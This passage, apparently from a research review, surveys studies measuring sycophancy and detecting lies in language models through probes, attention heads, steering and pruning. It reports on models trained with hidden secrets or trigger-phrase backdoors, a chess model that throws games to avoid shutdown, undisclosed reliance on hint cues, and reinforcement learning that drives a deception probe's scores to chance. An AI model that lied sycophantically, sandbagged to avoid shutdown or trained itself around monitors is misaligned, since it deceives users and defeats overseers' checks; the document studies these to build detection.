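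The other reply is that role-play and real deception may not be distinguishable in a language model. A human actor has a real personality to return to, but a base model can imitate almost any writer and has no personality of its own. The helpful assistant that developers train on top may just be the character it plays most often. On this view, it proves little that a model drops its role when told to stop. It matters more whether the model would drop the role by itself if the stakes became real. This is hard to test because the model would have to tell a real emergency from a fictional one, and researchers can't responsibly create a real one.

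## Measuring sycophancy and finding where it arises in the model

Researchers can produce sycophancy more easily than most lies, because they don't have to give the model a secret or a role. A mistaken remark from the user is often enough. It is harder to work out how many answers the remark changed, and whether the model still had the right answer when it agreed with the user.

### Counting changes towards the user

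The standard test for sycophancy is to ask a model each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong opinion from the user. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. They counted how many answers agreed with the user, how many were correct, and how many were wrong in some other way. Seven open models of similar size, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

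These rates overstate the effect of the remark. A model that guessed at random among four options would agree with the user 25% of the time even if the remark had no effect. Many researchers therefore keep only the questions that a model answers correctly without the remark, so that whenever it agrees with the user's incorrect answer, it has changed its own.

But answers also change by chance, and any added sentence can change the answer when the model is close to undecided. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) at first labeled every change towards the user's hint as sycophantic. They concluded that many of these changes were probably random, because hints sometimes moved answers in the opposite direction too.

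Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 yes/no questions and the user is wrong about all of them. These counts are invented.

| Model's plain answer | Questions | Changes after the remark | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, so it disagrees with the user | 500 | 120 towards the user | 24% |
| Wrong, so it already agrees with the user | 500 | 40 away from the user | 8% |

The remark gave the model no reason to disagree with the user, so the 8% is an estimate of how often answers change by chance. Subtracting it leaves a sycophancy rate of 16%. If the two groups differ in size, the researcher should subtract the percentages, not the counts.

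The correction is rough. The 8% figure may be too low, because the user's support could make a wrong answer more stable, or too high, because the model could be less sure of its wrong answers and change them more easily. A study that keeps only correctly answered questions has no second group, but it could estimate chance changes by adding an irrelevant remark instead of an opinion.

*BASIL* (2025), which proposes a different way to measure sycophancy, points out that a user's opinion can be valid evidence, so changing an answer because of it may be rational. Counting only the changes that reduce accuracy partly avoids mistaking rational changes for sycophancy, but it requires a known right answer, so it doesn't work for matters of opinion.

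Sycophancy rates from different papers are hard to compare, partly because researchers choose the user's wrong answer in different ways. Wang and colleagues picked it at random. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested closed models with the wrong option that was most plausible according to Llama 3.3 70B. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used whichever wrong option had the strongest effect on the model being studied. That choice suits a search for mechanisms but would exaggerate an ordinary sycophancy rate.

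The kind of pressure matters just as much. Shapira and colleagues measured how often two open models gave up a correct answer on school-level science and common-sense questions:

| What the user does | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| States a wrong answer or doubts the right one | 57.4% | 51.3% |
| Says they want a particular answer | 57.7% | 73.6% |
| Challenges the model's answer in a second message | 84.7% | 38.1% |
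| Gives an argument for a wrong answer | 89.7% | 72.1% |

Llama gave in more than twice as often as Qwen when the user challenged its answer, but Qwen gave in more often when the user simply wanted a particular answer. A benchmark that tests only one kind of pressure could rank either model as more sycophantic, depending on which kind it tests.

### Where the user's opinion takes effect

Wang and colleagues tracked which answer Llama 3.1 8B preferred at each layer using the logit lens, a method that converts a layer's activations into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the first ten layers, the model had no strong preference, whether or not the user had stated an opinion. The two cases diverged at around layers 16 to 19. When the user had stated an opinion, the user's answer was ahead from about layer 19, and the correct answer never built up a strong lead. The opinion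 therefore seems to have kept the correct answer from emerging, rather than overriding it after it had emerged.

They then swapped activations between the two cases at layer 32. Inserting the activations from the plain question reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the opposite swap raised it to 47%. But layer 32 is the model's last, so this comes close to swapping the finished answer and is little help in finding where the opinion first has an effect.

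Chen and colleagues traced the opinion to earlier layers of the same model by comparing two altered versions of each question. In one, the user stated a wrong opinion. In the other, which served as a control, nobody stated an opinion, but the right option swapped letters with a wrong one. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the plain question into each version, one layer at a time, to see when this restored the original letter. In the control, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. In the version with the user's opinion, it began to have an effect at around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model started to retrieve its answer.

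A few attention heads in these earlier layers carried the opinion. Switching off a small set of them removed most of Llama's sycophancy and barely reduced its accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads carried the opinion. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on Llama with questions that had no answer options, with opinions that came after the model's first answer, and with opinions that described an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Each time, eight of the ten most influential early heads were among the original ten.

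The overlap dropped to four heads when the user only asked, "Are you sure?" Several of the other heads involved carried the correct answer while the model was abandoning it, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer. Switching off the heads that carry a stated opinion might therefore do little when a user only expresses doubt. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) also found that information about sycophancy was concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers.

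In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying in 12 open models, including four from Qwen and two from Llama. The study ranked each model's heads twice, once by how differently they responded to a user's right and wrong opinions, and once by how differently they responded to true and false statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were on both lists. Pandey concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway.

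Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. This supports the idea that the heads help the model resist agreeing with the user and aren't needed for judging facts. The same check is less informative on Qwen3 8B, whose accuracy was 50% before and after, which is no better than guessing if half the statements were true.

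Chen and colleagues doubt that the heads Pandey found carry the user's opinion. They argue that comparing right opinions with wrong ones probably finds heads that respond to truth. The removal results fit this objection, since removing Chen and colleagues' heads made Llama less sycophantic and removing Pandey's made Gemma more so. The two studies may have found different parts of the process, with Chen and colleagues' heads bringing in the user's opinion and Pandey's marking it as false.

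### Agreement, praise and opinions

A model can flatter a user without agreeing with them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise. They found a direction for each behavior in the activations of Qwen3 30B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then added these directions to the activations while the models answered, a technique called steering.

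Averaged across layers, steering towards false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points in Qwen3 30B, 10.4 in Qwen3 4B and 7.1 in Llama. The largest change in either of the other two behaviours averaged at most 1.5 points. Steering praise in Llama had a much larger effect, 38.8 points, but also changed another behaviour by 7.9 points.

Praise and agreement therefore seem to be separate, and a model that stops flattering users may still accept their mistakes. The separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement is harder to interpret because the two differ only in whether the user's claim is true. The direction between them could be a truth direction like those that probes learn. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

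Earlier studies, including the one that introduced "persona vectors", steered sycophancy as a single trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this can still work because a direction found from mixed examples overlaps with several separate directions. Successful steering therefore isn't evidence that sycophancy has only one mechanism.

Agreement about facts may also differ from agreement about opinions. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) created conversations in which the user pushes back after the model has corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on a matter of opinion. They trained probes to recognize when the model gives in. In Gemma 3 12B, probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91, depending on which kind they were trained on. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs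 were only 0.70 and 0.61.

The steering directions for the two kinds were also similar in Gemma and nearly unrelated in Llama. Pandey, by contrast, found that agreement on contested opinions had its own direction in every model tested. The two studies don't directly conflict, because Pandey used an earlier generation of Gemma models and an opinion test without pushback. But researchers can't assume a sycophancy probe trained on factual questions will work on opinions.

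### Remedies and their side effects

Shapira and colleagues compared several ways of making Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B less sycophantic. Their own method, pruning, sets 1,000 of a model's billions of weights to zero. They choose weights whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely, and protect those that matter most for ordinary answers. The table compares pruning with steering and with a system prompt that discourages sycophancy. The last two rows for each model are scores on general knowledge tests.

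| | Original | Pruned | System prompt | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: gives in to an opinion or doubt | 57.4% | 37.5% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama: gives in to a later challenge | 84.7% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 83.2% |
| Llama: MMLU | 57.0% | 57.7% | 35.9% | 45.0% |
| Llama: TriviaQA | 62.4% | 61.6% | 37.2% | 21.6% |
| Qwen: gives in to an opinion or doubt | 51.3% | 29.4% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen: gives in to a later challenge | 38.1% | 14.8% | 31.9% | 33.3% |
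| Qwen: MMLU | 67.9% | 64.3% | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen: TriviaQA | 39.6% | 40.2% | 22.4% | 36.2% |

The prompt reduced Llama's sycophancy the most, but it lowered scores on each knowledge test by over 20 percentage points and hardly helped Qwen. Steering did little to reduce sycophancy in either model, and it raised the share of moral judgments that Llama reversed under pressure from 33% to 66%. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect, so the benefit of pruning came from the choice of weights.

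Pruning looks like the best remedy in the table, but it also makes the model harder to correct, which these tests don't measure. When a reliable source gave the original Llama the right answer to a question it had got wrong, the odds of that answer typically rose by a factor of about 460. After pruning, they rose by a factor of about 17. When Shapira and colleagues selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so accepting reliable corrections and giving in to misleading claims depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

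Steering can work better if it targets each kind of sycophancy separately. With one combined direction, Baez and colleagues reduced Llama's factual sycophancy to 11% and its opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many answers became unclear. With two separate directions, they reached 9% and 7%.

Fine-tuning can reduce sycophancy without removing the internal signal that Pandey studied. Pandey reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B by training them on 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A probe trained on sycophancy still detected false statements about as well as before.

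Meta's update from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B followed a similar pattern. Sycophancy on Pandey's test fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the sycophancy direction from the activations raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one, though the newer one started from a lower rate and so had more room to rise. Pandey suggests that this kind of training could be fragile, because a prompt that restores the path to agreement might bring the behaviour back.

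### Comparisons with closed models

Researchers studied sycophancy in models' outputs before looking for it inside the models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) distinguished biased feedback, giving in when asked "Are you sure?", adopting a user's stated answer, and repeating a user's mistakes. Researchers can test for all of these by prompting, so the tests work on closed models too. Sharma and colleagues also found that people and the models trained to predict their preferences gave higher ratings to responses that affirmed the user, which suggests one way training could encourage sycophancy.

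In a recent comparison, Shapira and colleagues tested four closed models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) alongside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When the user proposed a different answer, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source proposed it, the rates were 27% and 98%. The proposed answer was correct for half the questions, so these rates don't measure sycophancy alone. Opus 5 resisted users' mistakes partly because it resisted most proposed answers, including correct ones.

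The open models showed the same link as the closed ones between following users and following better sources. In both groups, the more an attempt to reduce sycophancy lowered a model's agreement with users, the more it tended to lower the model's use of credible sources. The correlation was 0.87 for the closed models and 0.90 for the open ones.

That pattern is better evidence of agreement between the two groups than any comparison of rates. Two closed models from the same company differed by 57 percentage points, so there is no typical closed-model rate. The open models in this test were also much smaller and older, so a ranking of the six models could not separate the effect of being open from the effects of size and age, or show whether open models in general are more sycophantic.

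Benchmarks of social sycophancy measure whether a model validates users' feelings, avoids direct advice or accepts how they describe a situation. Shapira and colleagues ran one of these, ELEPHANT, on their two open models. On its open-ended questions, Llama averaged 93.7% and Qwen 96.3%. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly rank the two models, and a higher score for a closed model would mean little. Pruning lowered these averages by less than two points, another sign that factual and social sycophancy need separate remedies.

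In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Wang and colleagues write that people widely condemned it for mirroring users' sentiments even when these were inaccurate or potentially harmful. Outsiders could see this behaviour in their own conversations and compare it with any answers they had saved from before the update. But they could not see what OpenAI had changed in training or inspect the weights before and after, so they had to rely on OpenAI for any explanation of the cause and could not test it on the model.

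The Llama update shows how much more outsiders could have learned with the weights. Long after Meta had released the old and new models, Pandey could still compare their attention heads and intervene on them. But Pandey could not see which part of Meta's new training had reduced the sycophancy, and outsiders still depend on the developer for that information.

### The dispute over whether sycophancy is lying

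Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, a sycophantic answer is a lie only if the model believes the opposite in the same conversation. Pandey's results point towards lying. In seven of the models, the heads most involved in sycophancy overlapped with those most involved when the model was told to lie, including 25 of the top 34 in Qwen3 8B and 26 of the top 72 in Llama 3.3 70B. But a head that responds to errors shows that the model has information about the error, not that it believes the user is wrong. Pandey uses "lying" for this internal signal and doesn't claim that the models intend to deceive.

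Shapira and colleagues think sycophancy is mostly a mistake about evidence, in which the model treats the user's remark as information and gives it too much weight. The closed models they tested followed an expert or a textbook more often than a user, and usually sided with the better source when the two disagreed.

Wang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because users who claimed to be experts had almost no extra influence on the seven models they tested. Wording a professor's opinion as "they believe" instead of "I believe" also reduced agreement. The difference may come from the prompts, since Shapira and colleagues described their outside sources as reliable. With those prompts, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which Wang and colleagues also tested, responded more strongly to the sources than to users.

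Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users in order to please them. They told the closed models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's mistake had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that the models agree to please, because a person doing so would probably answer differently when the user couldn't see the answer. But a model could also have learned to agree no matter who is reading, while still representing the right answer internally.

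Hopkins and colleagues say it is contested whether sycophantic answers are lies. The language model that checked their labels often classified such answers as not lies, and it changed 46% of the labels for "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a message differently if the message seems to be its own. The researchers suggest that a model with little confidence in its answer may change it because of the wording, without choosing to mislead.

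Whether a sycophantic model is lying or has changed its view may depend on the kind of pressure. When a user states an opinion, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the right answer never gets far ahead of the user's inside the model, which fits a changed view better than a lie. When a user only asks, "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found that some attention heads still carried the right answer as the model abandoned it, which is closer to a lie. Neither finding establishes what the model believes, and the logit lens can miss information that isn't yet in the form of an answer.

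A task like the French translation that exposed the secret-gender model would be a more direct test. A researcher could ask a model that has just agreed that Sydney is Australia's capital to plan a trip to the capital, and see whether the itinerary is for Canberra.

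## Repeating a result on other model families and sizes

Sycophancy probes transferred well between facts and opinions on Gemma 3 12B but much less well on Llama 3.1 8B, so a study of Gemma alone would have been misleading. Rerunning an experiment on a second model family is the easiest way to catch such mistakes, since the code, questions and labeling rules already exist. Running it on several sizes of one family then shows whether the result depends on scale.

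The researcher should keep as much as possible fixed, but some parts have to change with the model. Each model must write its own lies to keep the test on-policy. Layer numbers aren't comparable between networks of different depths, so *The Geometry of Lies* compares the middle of each model: layer 40 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, layer 20 of 40 in Mistral Small 24B, and layer 31 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B. The threshold needs a new value for each model because the scores are on different scales, but it can be set by the same rule, such as flagging 1% of answers to the same ordinary instructions. It's best to make these choices before seeing any results on the new model, because a search through many layers will often find one where the recipe seems to work by chance.

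### Liars' Bench and its four models

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench to test detectors on several kinds of lie and several model families. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B, in seven datasets. Two come from fine-tuned versions of these models, which hide the user's gender or answer wrongly after a trigger phrase. The other five use prompts instead of fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROC on Llama for one of the probes Kretschmar and colleagues trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, using activations from layer 20.

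| Dataset | The lie | Models with data | AUROC on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | States something false about the world | All four | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | Hides a trade based on inside information | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | 0.93 |
| Convincing game | Contradicts its own description of itself | Llama, Gemma | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong option when the right one could do harm | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | 0.41 |
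| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing a hazardous fact | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | 0.12 |

At the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, probes of this type had a balanced accuracy near 0.5 on most of the seven datasets, but their AUROCs varied much more. The AUROC of 0.12 is far below chance, probably because the probe scored denials of knowledge as honest. Of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset, 125 are such denials, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flagged every denial would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

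Each model has a different set of datasets, so the benchmark averages can't be used to rank the models. The same type of probe averaged 0.68 on Llama and 0.53 on Qwen, but Qwen has no data for the convincing game or insider trading, two of the three datasets that were easy on Llama. On the three datasets that Qwen does have, Llama averaged only 0.49. The method did fail to transfer to Gemma, which averaged 0.53 on three datasets where Llama averaged 0.96.

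An outside team got similarly poor results with other kinds of probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six detectors on activations from two depths of Mistral Small 24B, using the convincing game, the gender secret and both harm-pressure datasets. The detectors included logistic regression, difference of means, a two-direction truth probe and a classifier that can combine pairs of features. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48. Reading a deeper layer raised logistic regression's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the convincing game but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on harm-pressure choice.

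Moustafa and colleagues also trained a new probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It averaged 0.93, so the activations did differ between lies and honest answers, but the detectors had learned something else from their own training data. A probe trained on part of the test set can also learn that dataset's quirks, so 0.93 is an optimistic limit and doesn't prove that the activations contain a signal of lying.

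### A role-play direction that fails on Qwen

*The Geometry of Lies* tries to avoid such quirks with a direction that uses no examples from the benchmark. The researchers had each model play 12 deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor or an amnesiac witness, and 13 honest ones, such as a fact checker. In each role, the model answered the same 30 questions about workplace situations under five versions of the role's prompt, and Llama 3.1 70B judged how well it stayed in character. To get the direction, the researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of the honest roles from that of the deceptive ones. The method extends an earlier one that had ranked Llama's knowledge reports badly. The researchers had seen that failure before they added ten of the roles, so the knowledge reports weren't a blind test of the new method.

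They compared the direction with probes they trained on one dataset and tested on the others. The table gives average AUROCs at each model's middle layer and the share of role-play replies the judge rated as fully in character.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on one dataset | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Role-play direction | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
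| Replies fully in character | 69% | 28% | 68% | 96% |

The role-play direction did better on three of the four models and worse on Qwen. The choice of datasets doesn't explain the gap this time, because on the three prompted datasets used for Qwen, the direction averaged 0.44 for Qwen and 0.87 for Llama without further training.

Qwen often played its roles badly, so the researchers first suspected that the direction was averaging over poor performances. They moved the role description from the system prompt to the user's message and told Qwen to stay in character, which raised the share of replies fully in character from 28% to 69%. The direction's score rose only to 0.47. Most of the remaining problem came from the knowledge reports, where the original version had ranked honest answers above lies (AUROC 0.19), for reasons nobody has explained. Without that dataset, the improved version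 scored 0.67 and the ordinary probes 0.61.

The count of three models out of four also depends on the layer. The researchers repeated the comparison at 16 depths. The role-play direction beat the ordinary probes at all 16 on Llama, but at only nine on Mistral, seven on Gemma and six on Qwen. At one late layer of Qwen it reached 0.85, about level with the ordinary probe, but the researchers found that layer by looking through the results, so the finding would need a new test on other data.

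The results at strict thresholds are less encouraging for every family. The researchers set each cutoff to flag 1% of a dataset's own honest answers, which makes detection easier than a cutoff set on unrelated text because the threshold is adapted to the test. None of the six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models. A detector that ranks answers well can still miss every lie. For example, a probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama's knowledge reports at layer 40, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's usual threshold.

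To separate knowledge from wording, the researchers used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," as both the lie and the honest answer. They built a second direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and wrote that sentence into the model's reply after each one. They then compared this direction with 1,000 random ones, because a random direction can separate a small dataset fairly well by luck.

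| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge direction, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Level that 97.5% of random directions stay below | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The direction clearly beat chance on Llama and Mistral and barely did so on Qwen. The Gemma test had only 34 lies, too few to draw a conclusion. On the models that hide the user's gender, however, the same method scored 0.86 on Llama's version and only 0.44 on Mistral's, so a successful repeat on another model family supports only the specific result that was repeated.

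The role-play direction also lost its lead on data from outside the benchmark. It averaged 0.71 on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, built on Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 3 27B, while a probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.78. Including the tokens of the models' written reasoning raised the role-play direction's average to 0.80, so changing which text was scored made more difference than switching detectors.

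### One fitted detector for several small models

In all of these experiments, the researchers built a new detector for each model. Nyoma (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Rift*, that a probe fitted to one model family can detect lies in another without retraining.

To handle the mismatch between different models' vectors, Nyoma describes each vector by comparing it with reference vectors from the same model. The reference vectors come from 48 neutral prompts, which are the same for every model. Any other text is then represented by 48 numbers, each measuring how closely the text's vector points in the same direction as one reference vector. These lists have the same length in every model and can be compared across models. The probe still requires the new model's activations, and Nyoma rescaled the numbers using a batch of examples from each model.

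The test used 24 facts and three small models: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Hugging Face's SmolLM2 1.7B. Each model answered honestly and also lied as part of a role-play. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.93. The average was 0.82 when the lie also came from a different kind of prompt, a bluffing game.

However, the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could have detected length rather than lying. Nyoma checked this by padding the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. When probes were trained on Qwen and tested on SmolLM2, or the reverse, the AUROC stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. For the probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, which means the probe still separated the two groups but with the labels reversed. The filler also changed Phi-3's activations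 a lot, so the drop could mean either that the original result depended on length or that the padding broke it.

The remaining result is for one pair of models under 2 billion parameters, tested on a few facts with instructed lies. The method is worth testing on larger models because it would allow comparisons that separately fitted probes don't. A good first step would be to write honest and lying prompts of the same length and format, which would make the filler unnecessary.

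### Comparing sizes within a family

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) provided early evidence on model size but did not compare families. Its abstract mentions both Llama and Qwen, but the six models listed in its methods all come from the Qwen2.5 family. Four are ordinary models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two are reasoning versions from DeepSeek with 1.5 and 7 billion.

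Each model wrote short arguments for the right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and a probe on the last token classified the arguments as deceptive or not. Accuracy was at chance for 1.5B models, 70% to 80% for the larger ordinary models and about 90% for the 7B reasoning model. But GPT-based checks classified only 66.5% of the 1.5B model's intended deceptions as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. A small model also isn't lying if it defends a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. The probe may therefore have scored poorly on small models partly because fewer of their intended deceptions were real lies.

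*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found no such improvement in Gemma 3, where its probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every size from 1B to 27B. The two results may not conflict, because the probes had different tasks. Boxo and colleagues used the same prompt for both kinds of argument and changed only the option the model had to defend, so the probe needed some information about which option was wrong. In the Gemma experiment, honest and deceptive answers followed different system prompts, so the probe could separate them by detecting which prompt was used.

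There is good evidence that the Gemma probes detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. On the 4B and 27B models, the probe did equally well on these examples and on real lies. Even a 1B model can represent which instruction it received, which would explain why size made no difference.

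The differences between sizes appeared when the researchers told the models to answer in another style, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The table gives average AUROCs over eight styles for probes trained on ordinary answers.

| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual style | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Eight new styles | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The study suggests that larger models follow style instructions more closely, which removes the cues that the probe had learned. The study's new probes, trained at 4B and 27B on answers in four of the styles, scored 0.98 at both sizes on the other four. The study concludes that the apparent weakness of large models came from narrow training data.

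The choice of layer probably explains more of the difference at 27B than the training data does. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, the 27B probe without style training averaged 0.92 on the eight styles, up from 0.49. Varied training then raised the score on the four held-out styles from 0.92 to 0.98, a useful but much smaller gain. The 4B probe without style training also improved, from 0.76 to 0.91, but the study explains the change only for 27B. Concluding that lies are harder to detect in a larger model requires testing several layers.

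### Thirty-one models from 2 billion to a trillion parameters

In the largest comparison, Cooney and colleagues ran their four detectors on trivia lies from 31 open-weight models. They compared the detectors' balanced accuracy with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, because parameter counts don't reliably indicate capability across model generations. For example, Artificial Analysis rates Llama 3.3 70B below the reasoning version of Qwen 3.5 2B, although the Llama model has far more parameters.

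All four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlations between accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by either measure gives the same order, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. All four correlations were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.41 allows many exceptions. For example, the probe on the answer to "did you lie?" scored 0.80 on Qwen3 14B and 0.76 on the larger Qwen3 32B. Even on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models, the best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning scored 0.91.

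The trend is encouraging, but it has several possible causes. More capable models may represent their own lies more clearly, as the researchers suggest. They also know more trivia, so their correct answers to neutral questions are less likely to be lucky guesses, which makes the labels more reliable. Newer models also differ from older ones in training data and reasoning. More than half of the models came from Qwen or Gemma, and related models tend to behave alike, so the sample amounts to fewer than 31 independent tests.

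None of this shows how well detectors work on trained lies at different model sizes. The model organisms on which the same detectors did much worse all came from two 27B models, so there is no range of sizes to compare. A team could train the same secret into several sizes of Qwen 3.5, but it would have to check that each model had learned the secret. Otherwise a detector might appear to improve with scale only because the small models weren't lying.

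Deception is even harder to detect when a model has been trained to avoid the detector. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* describes an experiment in which Gupta and Jenner (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, to lower a probe's scores while keeping the outputs deceptive. The scores fell to chance. They tested only the probe used in training, so a new probe might still have found the deception.

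When Nyoma asked models to make their lies sound natural, the detector still separated every lie from the truthful answers. But telling a model to hide its lies is a much weaker test than training it against the detector, because training changes the model's weights and can gradually favour whatever internal pattern the detector misses. A developer could cause this by accident if it used a lie detector to decide which answers to reward. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models against a detector, and they suggest doing so as a next step.

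### New kinds of lie

A detector can also work on several model families and sizes but fail on a different kind of lie. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families in 12 situations. In one, a chess model learns that its developers will shut it down if its rating rises too high, then picks a bad move and defends it. In another, stars mark the supposedly correct options, and the model follows a star to a wrong answer but doesn't mention the star when explaining its choice.

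They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies by reading a conversation and answering a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mixture of lies closed the gap between the two groups.

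The detectors worked best on new lies that resembled the ones they were trained on. Training on cases where a model denied being able to work with ASCII text helped a detector recognize deliberate mistakes in chess, since both involve pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned surface patterns instead of a general idea of deceit. The labels may also explain some of the failure, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. If some of the supposed lies were sincere answers or random changes, the detectors may have had no common property to learn.

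Larger models often did better without any fine-tuning. Prompted to judge the conversations, Qwen3 235B had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the prompt. Models of every size did better when asked whether an AI in a transcript had lied than when asked about their own answer. GPT-5 decided the final labels, so the near-perfect scores partly measure agreement with GPT-5 and don't guarantee that Qwen would catch lies GPT-5 missed. The researchers chose Gemma for fine-tuning because it had room to improve, and their experiments on Qwen3 235B were inconclusive because it had almost no room. The failure on new lies is therefore well documented only for Gemma.

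### Quirks of particular families

Testing only one model family can mislead a researcher even when no detector is involved. Hopkins and colleagues measured how often models lied in their 12 situations. The rate fell from 23.8% in the 80B Qwen3 model to 20.1% in the 235B one, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss family it rose from 25.6% at 20B to 41.7% at 120B. Two studies, each covering one of these families, could have drawn opposite conclusions about how size affects honesty in general.

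Llama 3.3 70B's false confessions are another such quirk, and they could lead a researcher to reject follow-up questions as a method when the problem is mostly with the model. Researchers therefore need to check how the ordinary model in each new family answers the same questions.

When repeating a result on another model, a researcher should also confirm that the model did what the prompt asked. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Qwen2.5 72B was fully in character in 15% of replies for the original eight deceptive roles under the original prompts, compared with 97% for Gemma. Eleven roles had fewer than 20 usable replies out of 150, so the researchers had to accept weaker role-play from Qwen than from the other models. If they had reported only the detector's score, readers couldn't have told whether the signal was missing or the model hadn't played the role. The judge was a Llama model, and the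 researchers report no comparison with human ratings, so it may also have rated some model families more strictly than others.

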